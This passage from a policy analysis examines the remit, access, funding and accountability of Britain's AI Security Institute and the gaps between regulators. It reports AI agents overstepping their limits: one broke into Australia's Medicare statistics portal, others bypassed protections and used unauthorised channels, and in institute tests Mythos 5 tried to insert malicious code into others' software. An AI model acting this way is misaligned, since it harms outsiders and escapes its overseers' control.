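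4. Adding privacy and discrimination to the remit would therefore cost AISI some of its access.

The first step is true, and there is some evidence for the second. Anthropic let government researchers examine systems at several stages of development and used their findings to improve its defences. The company's lawyers would probably have objected if the researchers could also have fined it. The American centre cannot impose fines either, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in making agreements with it. The Tony Blair Institute thought AISI would lose its position as a trusted technical body if it became a regulator.

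However, companies may have other reasons to cooperate. They get expert testing and some good publicity, and may hope to avoid stricter laws. The argument also takes for granted that the developers decide who sees their models, which turned out to be wrong in September 2026:

- **1 September:** Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. The Financial Times later reported that AISI had not received it beforehand, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release at about this time, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.
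- **22 September:** Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.
- **24 September:** Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, as Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, also recorded. A British official confirmed Politico's report the next day.
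- **11 October:** The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news, and said that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately responded to questions.

The 17 days run from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, but the difficulty had begun almost six weeks before the reversal, with the release of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not explain at the time why it had withheld that model, so it is unclear whether the White House had already asked it to.

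AISI had dropped bias from its remit 19 months earlier and had never had the power to fine anyone, but neither protected its access. The White House's objection was unrelated to the remit. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to go first "because they're American companies" and to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* similarly describes the June executive order as giving the American government an exclusive preview before any trusted partner. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites an August CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI already needed official approval for their lists of early users. The White House called participation voluntary.

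AISI regained its access through private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. A wider remit might have made Narayan's task harder. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech for the loss of Mythos 5.1 and called the country "the global leader in censorship". Officials in Washington might have been slower to change their minds if AISI had just published a study of political bias in American chatbots. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it. Byrne's complaint also shows that a narrow remit gives AISI only limited protection, since Ofcom, not AISI, regulates online speech in Britain.

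Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew a different lesson from the loss of Mythos 5.1, arguing that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute went further and called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

A legal right of access would help if a company were reluctant. It would help less if the White House opposed access, because an American company might then face contradictory demands from two governments and could avoid Britain's by not offering the model there. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1, even though the EU could by then fine model developers. This is weak evidence about what a compulsory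 testing law would achieve, because ENISA does not impose those fines and the EU's powers apply mainly after release.

The access argument is therefore a reasonable case for denying AISI the power to fine, but a weaker one for limiting the subjects its staff can study. Developers might well restrict access if AISI sent every discrimination finding to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, but they and AISI could agree in advance what it would share. The Tony Blair Institute suggested letting AISI pass information to regulators for defined purposes while protecting trade secrets.

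### Surviving a change of government

AISI has no statute of its own, so a new minister could close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. Its supporters therefore have reason to keep it out of disputes between the parties. Nearly all politicians oppose helping terrorists make nerve agents, but they disagree about what counts as discrimination or harmful speech. If a government disliked the institute's conclusions on those subjects, it might close the whole institute, including its work testing AI for weapons risks.

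The record so far is consistent with this argument but does not prove it. A Conservative government founded AISI, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. Trump kept the American institute under a new name, although his commerce secretary disliked much of what he thought it stood for. But the American institute had worked on ways to counter misinformation, a highly divisive subject, and it survived, although it lost part of its remit as a result.

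A narrow remit can also cost an institute support. The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, said that by renaming AISI the government had only drawn attention to its "limited relevance". It noted that China, France and the United States were concentrating on faster adoption of AI. A minister looking for savings could also argue that an institute has limited relevance if it studies only disasters that have not happened.

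The more basic objection is that removing bias from the remit was itself a political decision. Kyle chose which harms the government's best-equipped testers would focus on, and people who are more likely to lose a job because of a biased tool than to suffer a chemical attack could reasonably have chosen differently. AISI has not avoided politics altogether either, and it survived its staff's research on how chatbots change people's political opinions.

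Kyle's defenders might reply that even measuring bias involves taking sides. Suppose the recruitment tool in the supermarket example gives identical scores to CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, which makes it fair by one common definition. It may still put 20% of the men and 12% of the women above the cut-off, because more of the women have gaps in their employment. That makes it unfair by another definition. The American government has told its agencies to give low priority to cases based on the second definition, while British law still allows applicants to bring them. A tester who reported only one of these results would appear to favour one side.

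AISI could publish both results and leave the legal judgement to a tribunal. Somebody would still have to decide which groups to compare and which jobs to use, but AISI's staff make similar choices when they decide which cyberattacks to simulate.

Legislation is another way to make an institute last. The Tony Blair Institute recommended establishing AISI in law as an independent body whose technical work ministers could not easily direct. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that was supposed to become independent but never did, and thought this had made the centre less effective. A later government could still repeal the law, but it would need a vote in Parliament, whereas Kyle was able to change the institute by announcement. The Tony Blair Institute also cautioned against describing AISI's role only in terms of national security.

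### Authorities that already have the powers

Privacy, equality and consumer law already apply to AI, and the authorities that enforce these laws have legal powers that AISI lacks. If AISI also gave opinions on discrimination, an employer might get different answers from AISI and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. On this argument, AISI should instead deal with the dangers that no existing authority has the skills to examine.

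These authorities are also further from ministers than AISI is, which is a good reason not to make AISI the main judge of bias in government. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the use of AI in the public sector. If a government department used a biased system to choose which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud, AISI's staff would be examining a system that their own ministers might have promoted. The Information Commission could investigate it without a minister's permission. Ministers have a say in the Commission's senior appointments, but it is still much more independent than AISI.

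The Tony Blair Institute accepted most of this reasoning. It argued that existing regulators know their fields and are best placed to deal with AI in them, but found that many lacked the money, powers and technical staff to do so. Some uses of AI, such as educational technology, had no regulator, and misinformation affected several fields at once. The government had set aside £10 million to build regulators' abilities in AI, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade.

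The two figures are not quite comparable, because regulators can also spend some of their ordinary budgets on AI. Still, a ratio of 40 to 1 suggests that ministers relied on these authorities to deal with AI but gave them little help. The Tony Blair Institute concluded that a law limited to frontier models would be justified only if it came with more money for existing regulators and a plan to close the known gaps.

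Supporters of the division can accept this objection and ask ministers to fund the regulators properly, which would not require AISI to change. Without that funding, the regulators will still have their legal powers, but few people will benefit from them.

### The split of Britain's financial regulator

British ministers have divided a regulator along similar lines before. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) used to supervise both the soundness of banks and their treatment of customers. The government abolished it after the financial crisis of 2008, in which taxpayers had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland and others. On 1 April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, began supervising the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, and a separate Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began supervising the treatment of customers and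 the conduct of markets.

The FSA's history illustrates Biber's theory well. Customers complain every day, but a bank with too little capital can look healthy until the week it fails. In its 2011 report on the Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA admitted that before the crisis it had paid too little attention to whether banks had enough capital and ready cash, partly because it had given priority to how they treated customers. The goal it neglected, preventing a rare but enormous failure, is the one that most resembles AI security. This is a serious reason not to make AISI handle everyday complaints.

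Bank stability regulation has worked fairly well since the split. No large British bank has needed a taxpayer rescue. When the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble in March 2023, the Bank of England arranged its sale to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and depositors kept their money. But governments also made banks hold much more capital after 2008, which may explain more of the improvement than the split does.

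Conduct regulation also remained active. In November 2014 the FCA fined five banks £1.1 billion over failings in their foreign exchange trading, and two months later it capped the cost of payday loans. The two regulators can also act together, as they did in 2022 when they fined the bank TSB almost £49 million for a failed computer upgrade that had locked customers out of their accounts.

One of the FCA's worst failures involved a firm it only partly regulated. London Capital & Finance sold bonds to more than 11,000 people and collapsed in 2019, owing them about £237 million. The FCA had authorised the firm, but selling these bonds was largely outside the activities it regulated. Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge who investigated for the government, found that FCA staff had not looked at the business as a whole. They had the powers to do so and had received warnings, but concentrated too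 much on the part that the rules covered.

The comparison has limits. Both financial regulators have strong powers from Parliament and are funded by the firms they supervise. When the government removed bias from AISI's remit in 2025, it did not create or strengthen another body to deal with it. The financial regulators also have a legal duty to coordinate and a right to information from the same banks, whereas AISI has neither because it has no statute.

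The two financial regulators can also want opposite things from the same firm. A large fine for mistreating customers, for example, may weaken a fragile bank, so the law lets the PRA stop the FCA from taking an action that would threaten financial stability. Testing a model for bias would seldom conflict in this way with testing it for weapons risks. The most likely conflict would be over access. A developer facing a discrimination claim might stop sharing its models, and Britain has no rule for deciding whether bias testing or weapons testing should then take priority.

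## Which harms are covered and which fall between bodies

British law lists the activities that the financial regulators supervise, and London Capital & Finance caused harm largely through activities that were not on the list. Neither Britain nor Australia has a comparable list for the harms of AI. Officials decide case by case whether a harm is a "security" matter, and a body that doesn't take a case may assume that another has.

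### What makes a harm a "security" harm

Ministers' speeches and decisions suggest at least four tests:

- Malicious intent: somebody means to cause the harm, like a terrorist who asks a model for help with a nerve agent.
- Severity: the harm could kill many people or do damage on a similar scale.
- National interest: the harm threatens the state, or services the whole country depends on, more than it threatens particular individuals.
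- Remedy: the people best placed to respond are engineers or intelligence staff, who may have to work quickly and in secret. Harms that call for an explanation, compensation or a court order belong with other authorities.

AISI's remit does not follow any one of these tests. It includes loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending it, and images of child sexual abuse, which severely harm children but do not threaten the state.

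Severity also depends on whether harm is measured per person or in total. Each applicant wrongly rejected by a biased recruitment tool loses an interview, which is a modest loss. If a popular tool wrongly rejected 100,000 people over several years, the total harm might exceed that of many cyberattacks. But because the harm would build up gradually, ministers would not have to hold an emergency meeting about it.

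The table applies the tests to four kinds of harm that came up in 2026. "Yes" means the test points towards a security body.

| Case | Malicious intent | Severity | National interest | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into a government health portal | No | Not this time, but a similar breach could be grave | Yes | Yes |
| AI-made sexual images of real people | Yes | Grave for each victim, but not a mass disaster | No | Partly |
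| Personal data inside trained models | No | Rarely | Rarely | Partly |
| AI in hiring and management | Rarely | Only if many small losses add up | No | No |

Assigning cases by intent would send the sexual images, but not the health portal, to a security institute. Assigning them by national interest would do the reverse. Hiring is the only case that every test would assign in much the same way, and its victims are the least likely to know that AI was involved.

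### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Before dawn on 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body, then broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

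OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent and three months after the breach occurred.

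Several Australian bodies had a remit for this incident, but none had an obvious power over OpenAI. Services Australia had to secure its own portal, cyber security officials deal with attacks on government systems, and the AI Safety Institute studies both what models can do and how they affect people. The institute only advises, and the government had not gone ahead with binding rules on AI. Australia's privacy regulator would have had a clear reason to act if the agent had taken personal information, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence of that. A criminal case would also be difficult, because computer crime laws generally require that a person meant to break in.

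Services Australia's staff worked to close the hole, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. The breach also strengthened the case for an AI safety law, which the government hopes to introduce in 2027. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October and described new internal measures.

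Australia's institute has the kind of wide remit that some critics wanted for AISI, but it was still among the last to hear of the breach. That remit did not oblige OpenAI to tell it. Testing before release would not have caught the agent either, because OpenAI had not released it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including weak controls on companies' internal use of models and the lack of compulsory incident reporting. AISI could therefore have been similarly late to learn of a breach of a British portal.

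DIGIT's *ICO secures better data protection from AI developers* (2026) reports that Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commission (which many people still call the ICO), asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent tests and uses of AI agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels, and got into outside systems such as Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

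So a rights authority was questioning the security institute about the institute's own field. On three of the four tests, a runaway agent has little to do with privacy, or even with individuals. But an agent that gets into other people's systems may well collect personal data there, and the ICO can ask about it without first deciding whether the case is really about security.

### Sexual images of real people

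Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, xAI's Grok, would turn ordinary photographs of women into sexual images. The users made these images deliberately, often to humiliate somebody, so the case easily meets the test of malicious intent. But a woman who finds such an image of herself online mostly needs someone to remove it and prevent more, which is work for a regulator or the police.

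Two British regulators had both a remit and the power to fine. Ofcom investigated X under the Online Safety Act. Andrew Breeze, an Ofcom director, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that one ground for the investigation was whether X had taken people's privacy properly into account (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The ICO opened its own investigations into xAI, according to SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection*.

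Some AI tools may fall outside Ofcom's remit. Breeze told the committee that AI chatbots and image generators were new activities that did not fall squarely within online safety law. The Act's main duties apply to search engines and to services on which people share material with each other. Ofcom can clearly act against the company if Grok posts an image publicly on X, but it may have no such power if a man makes the same image in a separate app where he deals only with the model. Police in England and Wales could still pursue him, because creating such an image of an adult without consent is a crime, but prosecuting him would leave the app available to others.

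AISI, a security body, has a criminal misuse team that works on AI-made images of child sexual abuse, but no minister has given it the same task for adult victims. This split is odd because an image model with poor safeguards may well produce both kinds of image, and testing for one will probably reveal something about the other. Unlike AISI, the ICO and Ofcom can impose penalties, but their investigations into Grok began after the images had spread.

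### Personal data inside trained models

Developers train large models on text from the internet, which is full of personal details. A model can then repeat a private address or attach a false story to a real name without anyone intending it. The harm to each person is usually small, but it can be serious for someone hiding from a violent partner.

William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO's remit extends to anywhere in the AI supply chain where companies process personal data, from training a model to running an app on somebody's phone. The ICO can also fine developers.

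People have a legal right, in some circumstances, to have their data deleted, but there is no good way to delete it from a trained model. A shop can remove a row from its customer database, whereas what a model learned about a person is spread across billions of numbers that also store everything else it learned. The developer could retrain the model without that person's data, which would be enormously expensive, or add a filter that blocks the model from giving the answer. The filter leaves the information inside the model, where a determined attacker may get it out.

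Malcolm acknowledged that when a model cannot delete the data, the regulator has to take a view on which "blocks, safeguards and filters" might give effect to the right. He also described a tension between fairness and the rule that organisations should use no more personal data than they need. A model trained on more data about more kinds of people may treat them more fairly, so a data protection authority that reads the rule strictly could worsen the discrimination that an equality body is trying to prevent.

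In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had made or promised changes in response to its scrutiny: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to DIGIT, the changes included clearer information about how the companies use personal data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO also set out its position on whether a model can contain personal data. It is checking whether the developers keep their promises.

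This is more than AISI could have demanded. The ten companies include DeepSeek, which is Chinese, but not xAI, which the ICO was investigating over Grok. Some of the changes are still only promises, and clearer information does not remove personal details, such as addresses, from a model. The ICO also accepted that current ways of training models are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, and it raised the problem with the government. A regulator might be legally right to fine every developer for this and still have no alternative method to recommend.

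AISI could help with part of this. Its staff attack models to test their safeguards, and extracting personal data is a similar kind of attack. But Kyle's 2025 documents did not mention privacy, so whether AISI's testers should look for leaked addresses now depends on how they read their remit.

### AI in hiring and management

More bodies cover work than any of the other three fields. In the supermarket example, the rejected applicants could turn to the Information Commission, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) or an employment tribunal, all of which have legal powers. A worker whose employer uses software to monitor her has the same choice.

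But these bodies mostly wait for a complaint. Rijo (2026) points out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that AI already helps employers decide whom to hire and whom to flag, and that people may never find out a machine was involved. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

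An employer might use software that compares a warehouse worker's speed with her colleagues' and marks her as a poor performer, without allowing for her bad back. Her manager accepts the result and sends her a written warning that does not mention the software. If she knew all this, she could argue that the employer had discriminated against her because of a disability, but the warning gives her no reason to suspect that software was involved.

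The legal safeguards for automated decisions may not help the worker, because her employer will reply that the manager made the decision. The human rights committee concluded that a human's mere presence is not meaningful involvement, but somebody would have to find out whether this manager ever overrules the software. The worker could ask for the data her employer holds about her, which might reveal the score, but few people would think to do that over a single warning.

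No British labour inspector routinely checks whether such software is accurate. The Fair Work Agency would look at the warehouse worker's pay, and a tribunal would look at her dismissal if the case got that far. The government has focused mostly on jobs and growth. When wages came up in July in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the minister Kate Dearden said that AI could bring higher productivity, better pay and more flexibility if firms used it well. In October the Treasury promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry. That work may help the country prepare for redundancies, but it will not explain why the warehouse worker got her letter.

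### Four ways for a harm to go unhandled

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined whether existing law protects people from AI, and in its report of 14 September 2026 it called that law "patchy and confused". The committee found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them, and that the gaps between them will leave some people without redress. Its inquiry lasted more than a year and included over 70 written submissions and ten public hearings.

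The word "gaps" covers several different problems, which need different repairs.

**Some harms fall within no regulator's remit.** When the committee's chair asked whether anything fell outside the responsibilities of all three regulators in the room, Breeze said that nothing immediately came to mind, but then mentioned chatbots and image generators. Complete gaps are fairly rare because data protection and equality law apply to the whole economy. They tend to appear at the edges of older laws, when a new product does something that Parliament did not anticipate. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave the committee a fair summary in October 2025 when he said that "AI is regulated in the UK, but only incidentally and not well" (quoted in Computer Weekly).

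A gap in regulators' remits can also be partial. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the committee that healthcare has strong regulators with whom her staff can work on equality. The benefits system is less well regulated. She described how the tax authority, HMRC, had tried to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of those cases, the people had not left permanently. Some might have returned over the Irish land border, for example, or never boarded their flight. HMRC has to obey equality and data protection law, but no specialist body was responsible for checking beforehand whether the travel data was good enough.

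Some bodies' remits cover harms they have no power to prevent. AISI can find a danger but can only report it. The rights authorities are similarly limited before a product goes on sale. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which a company cannot sell until a regulator has approved them, and asked whether the witnesses could approve or refuse a new AI product. Stephenson said the EHRC could not. Malcolm said that organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but that the ICO has no veto.

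In a summary of its findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights said that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. It also found that the law applies mainly when somebody uses AI, so responsibility falls on the user rather than the designer. The committee considers developers too free to pass liability on to customers who have less money and less chance of spotting a fault. For instance, a supermarket that uses a biased recruitment tool must answer for the bias, although it cannot look inside the model.

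That is broadly right, but the committee's summary underplays one exception. Data protection law applies to the training of a model, before anyone uses it, and the ICO's agreements with ten developers show that a regulator can get commitments from the companies that design models. Equality law gives the EHRC no equally direct route to developers, because it mainly covers how employers, service providers and public bodies treat people.

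**Some bodies have the power to act but lack access or expertise.** The EHRC could investigate the warehouse, but only if its staff knew about the software and could test it or pay someone to. The ICO knows about the data inside models and has every power it needs, but has no practical way to delete one person's details. Some of this is improving. Malcolm told the committee that the Data (Use and Access) Act would let the ICO require technical reports and compel witnesses for the first time. For example, a technical report from xAI on how Grok handles photographs should be more useful to the ICO than a letter from the company's lawyers.

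Britain's difficulty here is partly that AISI has testers but no power to compel anybody, while the EHRC has the power to investigate but little money for testers.

The hardest failure to see is each body relying on another, because everyone involved can give a reasonable account of their own part. Breeze thought gaps unlikely "particularly given the cross-economy nature of my fellow panellists". Malcolm said the ICO had the powers it needed to the extent that a harm involved personal data. When a member asked whether existing powers were sufficient, Stephenson deferred to the other two on privacy and freedom of expression. All three were correct about their own law, but a listener could easily have concluded that somebody covered the remaining harms.

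If a chatbot persuaded a depressed man to stop taking his medicine, each responsible body could sensibly leave the case to another. Ofcom might regard it as an edge case. The ICO would look at what the company did with his messages, and the EHRC would ask whether the company had treated him worse because of his illness. The Competition and Markets Authority could act if the company had misled him about the product's safety, and the medicines regulator could act if the company had sold it as a medical device. AISI could study the chatbot but could not order the company to change it.

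Ministers can make the same mistake, as Kyle did when he relied on the Fairness Innovation Challenge to deal with bias just before the Challenge ended.

The Medicare breach combined the second and third failures, since Australia's institute had neither authority over OpenAI nor timely information. Sexual images from a separate app come closest to having no regulator. The problem with personal data in models is almost entirely technical. In hiring and management, authorities have the power to act but rarely learn the facts, and each can assume that a complainant will go to one of the others.

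The human rights committee's preferred solution was an AI law with a single new regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which reported two months later, looked mostly at the most advanced models, but some of the ten gaps it identified match the human rights committee's findings. Both committees found that public bodies cannot insist on testing an AI system before release or block a dangerous one, and that people harmed by AI lack an adequate route to redress. The business committee's other gaps include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, weak protection for whistleblowers, and extra risks from models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot take them back. The security side therefore has gaps too, despite the money and attention it receives.

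### Money and staff

On 24 October 2026 the government promised AISI £120 million on top of its £66 million a year, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement did not give a period for the extra money. If it were spread over four years, it would come to £30 million a year.

The EHRC's entire budget is £17.1 million a year. Stephenson told the human rights committee that the government set that figure in 2012 as the minimum the EHRC then needed to carry out its legal duties, and had not raised it since. She said this amounted to a 35% cut over ten years, and she expected only a small increase in the next financial year. Meanwhile, the EHRC had taken on new work, including the rules on reporting gender pay gaps. She said her staff would do much more on AI if the EHRC had more money.

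AISI's ordinary budget is therefore almost four times the EHRC's, and the October money would fund the EHRC for seven years at its frozen budget. The EHRC also has to cover pay, disability access, housing and the rest of discrimination law from that budget, so the gap in spending on AI must be much wider than the gap in budgets.

The ICO has several times the EHRC's income because organisations that handle personal data pay it a fee. But it supervises nearly every organisation in the country, and AI is only one of its subjects. Malcolm told the committee that the ICO could always do more with more resources, and that it has to concentrate on the areas where it can have the most effect.

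AISI has 100 or more technical staff, but comparable figures for regulators are harder to find. Breeze said that Ofcom employs about 100 technology experts, around 60 of whom work on AI and machine learning. Malcolm and Stephenson, answering the same question about resources, gave no such number for the ICO or the EHRC. Ofcom's figure shows that a regulator can hire these experts, so the shortage at the EHRC probably has more to do with money than with engineers being unwilling to work for a regulator.

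The October package had a similar tilt. Its four AI security items add up to £415 million:

- £165 million for protection against biological threats
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical computer systems
- £60 million for cyber defence

Much of this is defensible. A laboratory is expensive and testing the largest models takes a lot of computing power, but the EHRC would need neither to test recruitment tools, which a statistician can do with a few thousand CVs. The four CV and fairness projects that the government funded cost less than £500,000 in total, so an extra £2 million a year, about 3% of AISI's £66 million annual budget, could pay for quite a lot of such work.

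### What overlap would catch

Martin Landau (1969), an American political scientist, argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* that overlapping remits can make public administration more reliable, though reformers of government often treat them as waste. He observed that engineers build reliable systems out of unreliable parts in the same way, by adding spares. A car with two separate braking circuits, for example, can still stop if one leaks.

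Suppose two bodies each check every AI product, and each misses 20% of the serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, of those faults.

If a minister tells the two bodies to divide the work, each fault gets only one check, so 20% escape. If the division also assigns a tenth of the faults to neither body, all of that tenth escape, along with 20% of the rest. The total is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 28%, seven times the 4% that escape two independent checks.

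These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out the costs. Two checks take about twice the work of one. If the minister could get a single body's misses below 4% for the same money, that would be the better choice. Overlap also nearly doubles the chance of a false alarm. If each body wrongly objects to 5% of sound products, and either can hold a product back, developers will face unjustified delays on nearly 10% of them.

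The larger problem is that the two bodies' errors are rarely independent. They may use the same test software, hire from the same universities, or depend on the same documents from the developer. Each is then more likely to miss the faults that the other misses. If the first body misses 20% of faults and the second misses half of those, instead of a fifth, together they miss 10% of all faults instead of 4%.

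Worse, each body may check less carefully because it knows the other is also checking. If each then misses 45% of faults, together they miss 0.45 × 0.45, or just over 20%, and the minister is paying for two checks that protect about as well as one careful check.

| Arrangement | Faults missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Two independent checks on everything | 40 |
| Two checks, where the second misses half of what the first missed | 100 |
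| Divided work, one check on each fault | 200 |
| Two checks by bodies that rely on each other | About 203 |
| Divided work, with a tenth of faults left to nobody | 280 |

The many Australian agencies in the Medicare case were not independent checks, because they all learned of the breach from one email, which OpenAI sent when it chose to. Adding another agency would have changed nothing unless it had its own way of finding out about the breach.

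AISI and the ICO could do better than that because they get their information in different ways. AISI's staff test the model themselves, if the developer agrees. The ICO can require a company to hand over records, and it receives complaints from people when a chatbot repeats private information about them. To hide a leak of personal data, a developer would have to get it past AISI's testers, keep it out of its records and avoid complaints from the people affected.

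## Who answers when something is missed

Even two good checks will sometimes miss the same fault. Suppose AISI's staff test a model and find nothing alarming, and criminals later use it to help shut down a hospital's computers. Or suppose the ICO closes three complaints about a chatbot that reveals home addresses, and a violent man then uses it to find his former wife. In either case, people would want to know what the officials knew, why they didn't do more, and whether they would face any consequences.

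### What counts as accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He thought people had begun to use the word for almost anything they liked about government, so he limited it to a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

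A forum can be a minister, a parliamentary committee, a court or an auditor, among others. Consequences have to be possible, though they do not have to follow every time. They can be formal, like a fine or a dismissal, or informal, like damaging publicity.

This means that publishing a report is not enough for accountability, because it may be nobody's job to read the report and ask questions. A minister's power to give orders is not enough either, because accountability concerns what officials have already done.

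Bovens also suggested judging an arrangement by whether it lets voters and their representatives control officials, prevents abuses of power, and helps officials learn from mistakes. An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### AISI and the ICO compared

| | AISI | ICO (now the Information Commission) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own; part of the Cabinet Office | Data Protection Act 2018, which Parliament amended in 2025 |
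| Who appoints its leaders | The government | The King appoints the chair on ministers' advice |
| Who can dismiss them | The government | The King can remove the chair only if both Houses of Parliament ask him to |
| What it must publish | Nothing that a law specifies | An annual report to Parliament, among other documents |
| Freedom of information | Applies through the Cabinet Office, with exemptions | Applies directly, with limits on what it can reveal about companies |
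| Appeal to courts | Little to appeal against, as it gives no orders | Organisations can appeal to a tribunal against orders and fines |
| Complaints from people harmed by AI | No legal right | A legal right, if the complaint concerns their own data |

The ICO is the more accountable body on nearly every line. Freedom of information law also gives it some authority over AISI. If the Cabinet Office refuses to release an AISI document, the person who asked for it can complain to the ICO, which can order its release. The Cabinet Office could then appeal to a tribunal. It could also rely on exemptions for national security, commercial secrets and policy that ministers are still developing, and many AISI documents would fall under at least one.

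The ICO can punish the Cabinet Office too. In 2021 it fined the department £500,000 for publishing online the addresses of more than 1,000 people named in the New Year honours list, although it later cut the fine to £50,000. If an AISI test exposed people's data, the ICO could investigate in the same way.

The right to complain is weaker than it looks in the table. A tribunal can make the ICO deal with a complaint it has neglected, but cannot overturn the outcome. In 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled that the ICO need not decide the merits of every complaint. The ICO could therefore lawfully do almost nothing about the complaint from the woman in the second example.

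AISI cannot fine anyone or take a product off the market, so its defenders can fairly argue that it needs fewer checks. That mostly answers Bovens's concern about abuse of power, but it does not help voters find out whether AISI's staff are good at their job, and AISI's tests can themselves affect outsiders.

### When AISI's own tests went wrong

After the July 2026 tests in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against outsiders, the AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped the relevant work, investigated and published an incident report. In October, its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) looked further into why Mythos 5, the model in the worst case, had tried to slip malicious code into someone else's software. Anthropic, which made the model, did its own analysis.

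AISI's response was a good way to learn from mistakes. It has published more about its failure than many organisations would, and its staff are tightening the agents' internet access and monitoring evaluations in real time.

It was weaker as a way of holding AISI to account, because the published investigations came from the organisation that ran the test and the company that built the model. The minister's account to MPs was also rather general. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) discussed the incident together with others at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that existing security practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". That is a serious criticism of an institute whose job includes advising others on how to control AI. He did not explain why AISI's managers had not used those measures.

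### Which committees ask the questions

Each House of Commons select committee scrutinises a department or a subject. Committees can call witnesses, demand papers and publish their conclusions, but they cannot order a minister to change anything. The government normally replies to their conclusions within two months.

Until July 2026 the science committee covered both AISI and the ICO, because one department was responsible for both. When the government broke that department up, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, had trouble finding out which ministers to question. Two weeks after the government announced the changes, Civil Service World reported her saying that press reports about where the department's teams would go remained "unconfirmed" by ministers (*Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026).

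The Commons then reorganised its committees. According to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), Onwurah's committee kept an official remit over only the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. A new Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, under Liam Byrne, took on scrutiny of the enlarged business department.

AISI is in the Cabinet Office, so it formally falls within neither committee's remit. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee has traditionally scrutinised the Cabinet Office, but it usually examines the civil service and the constitution.

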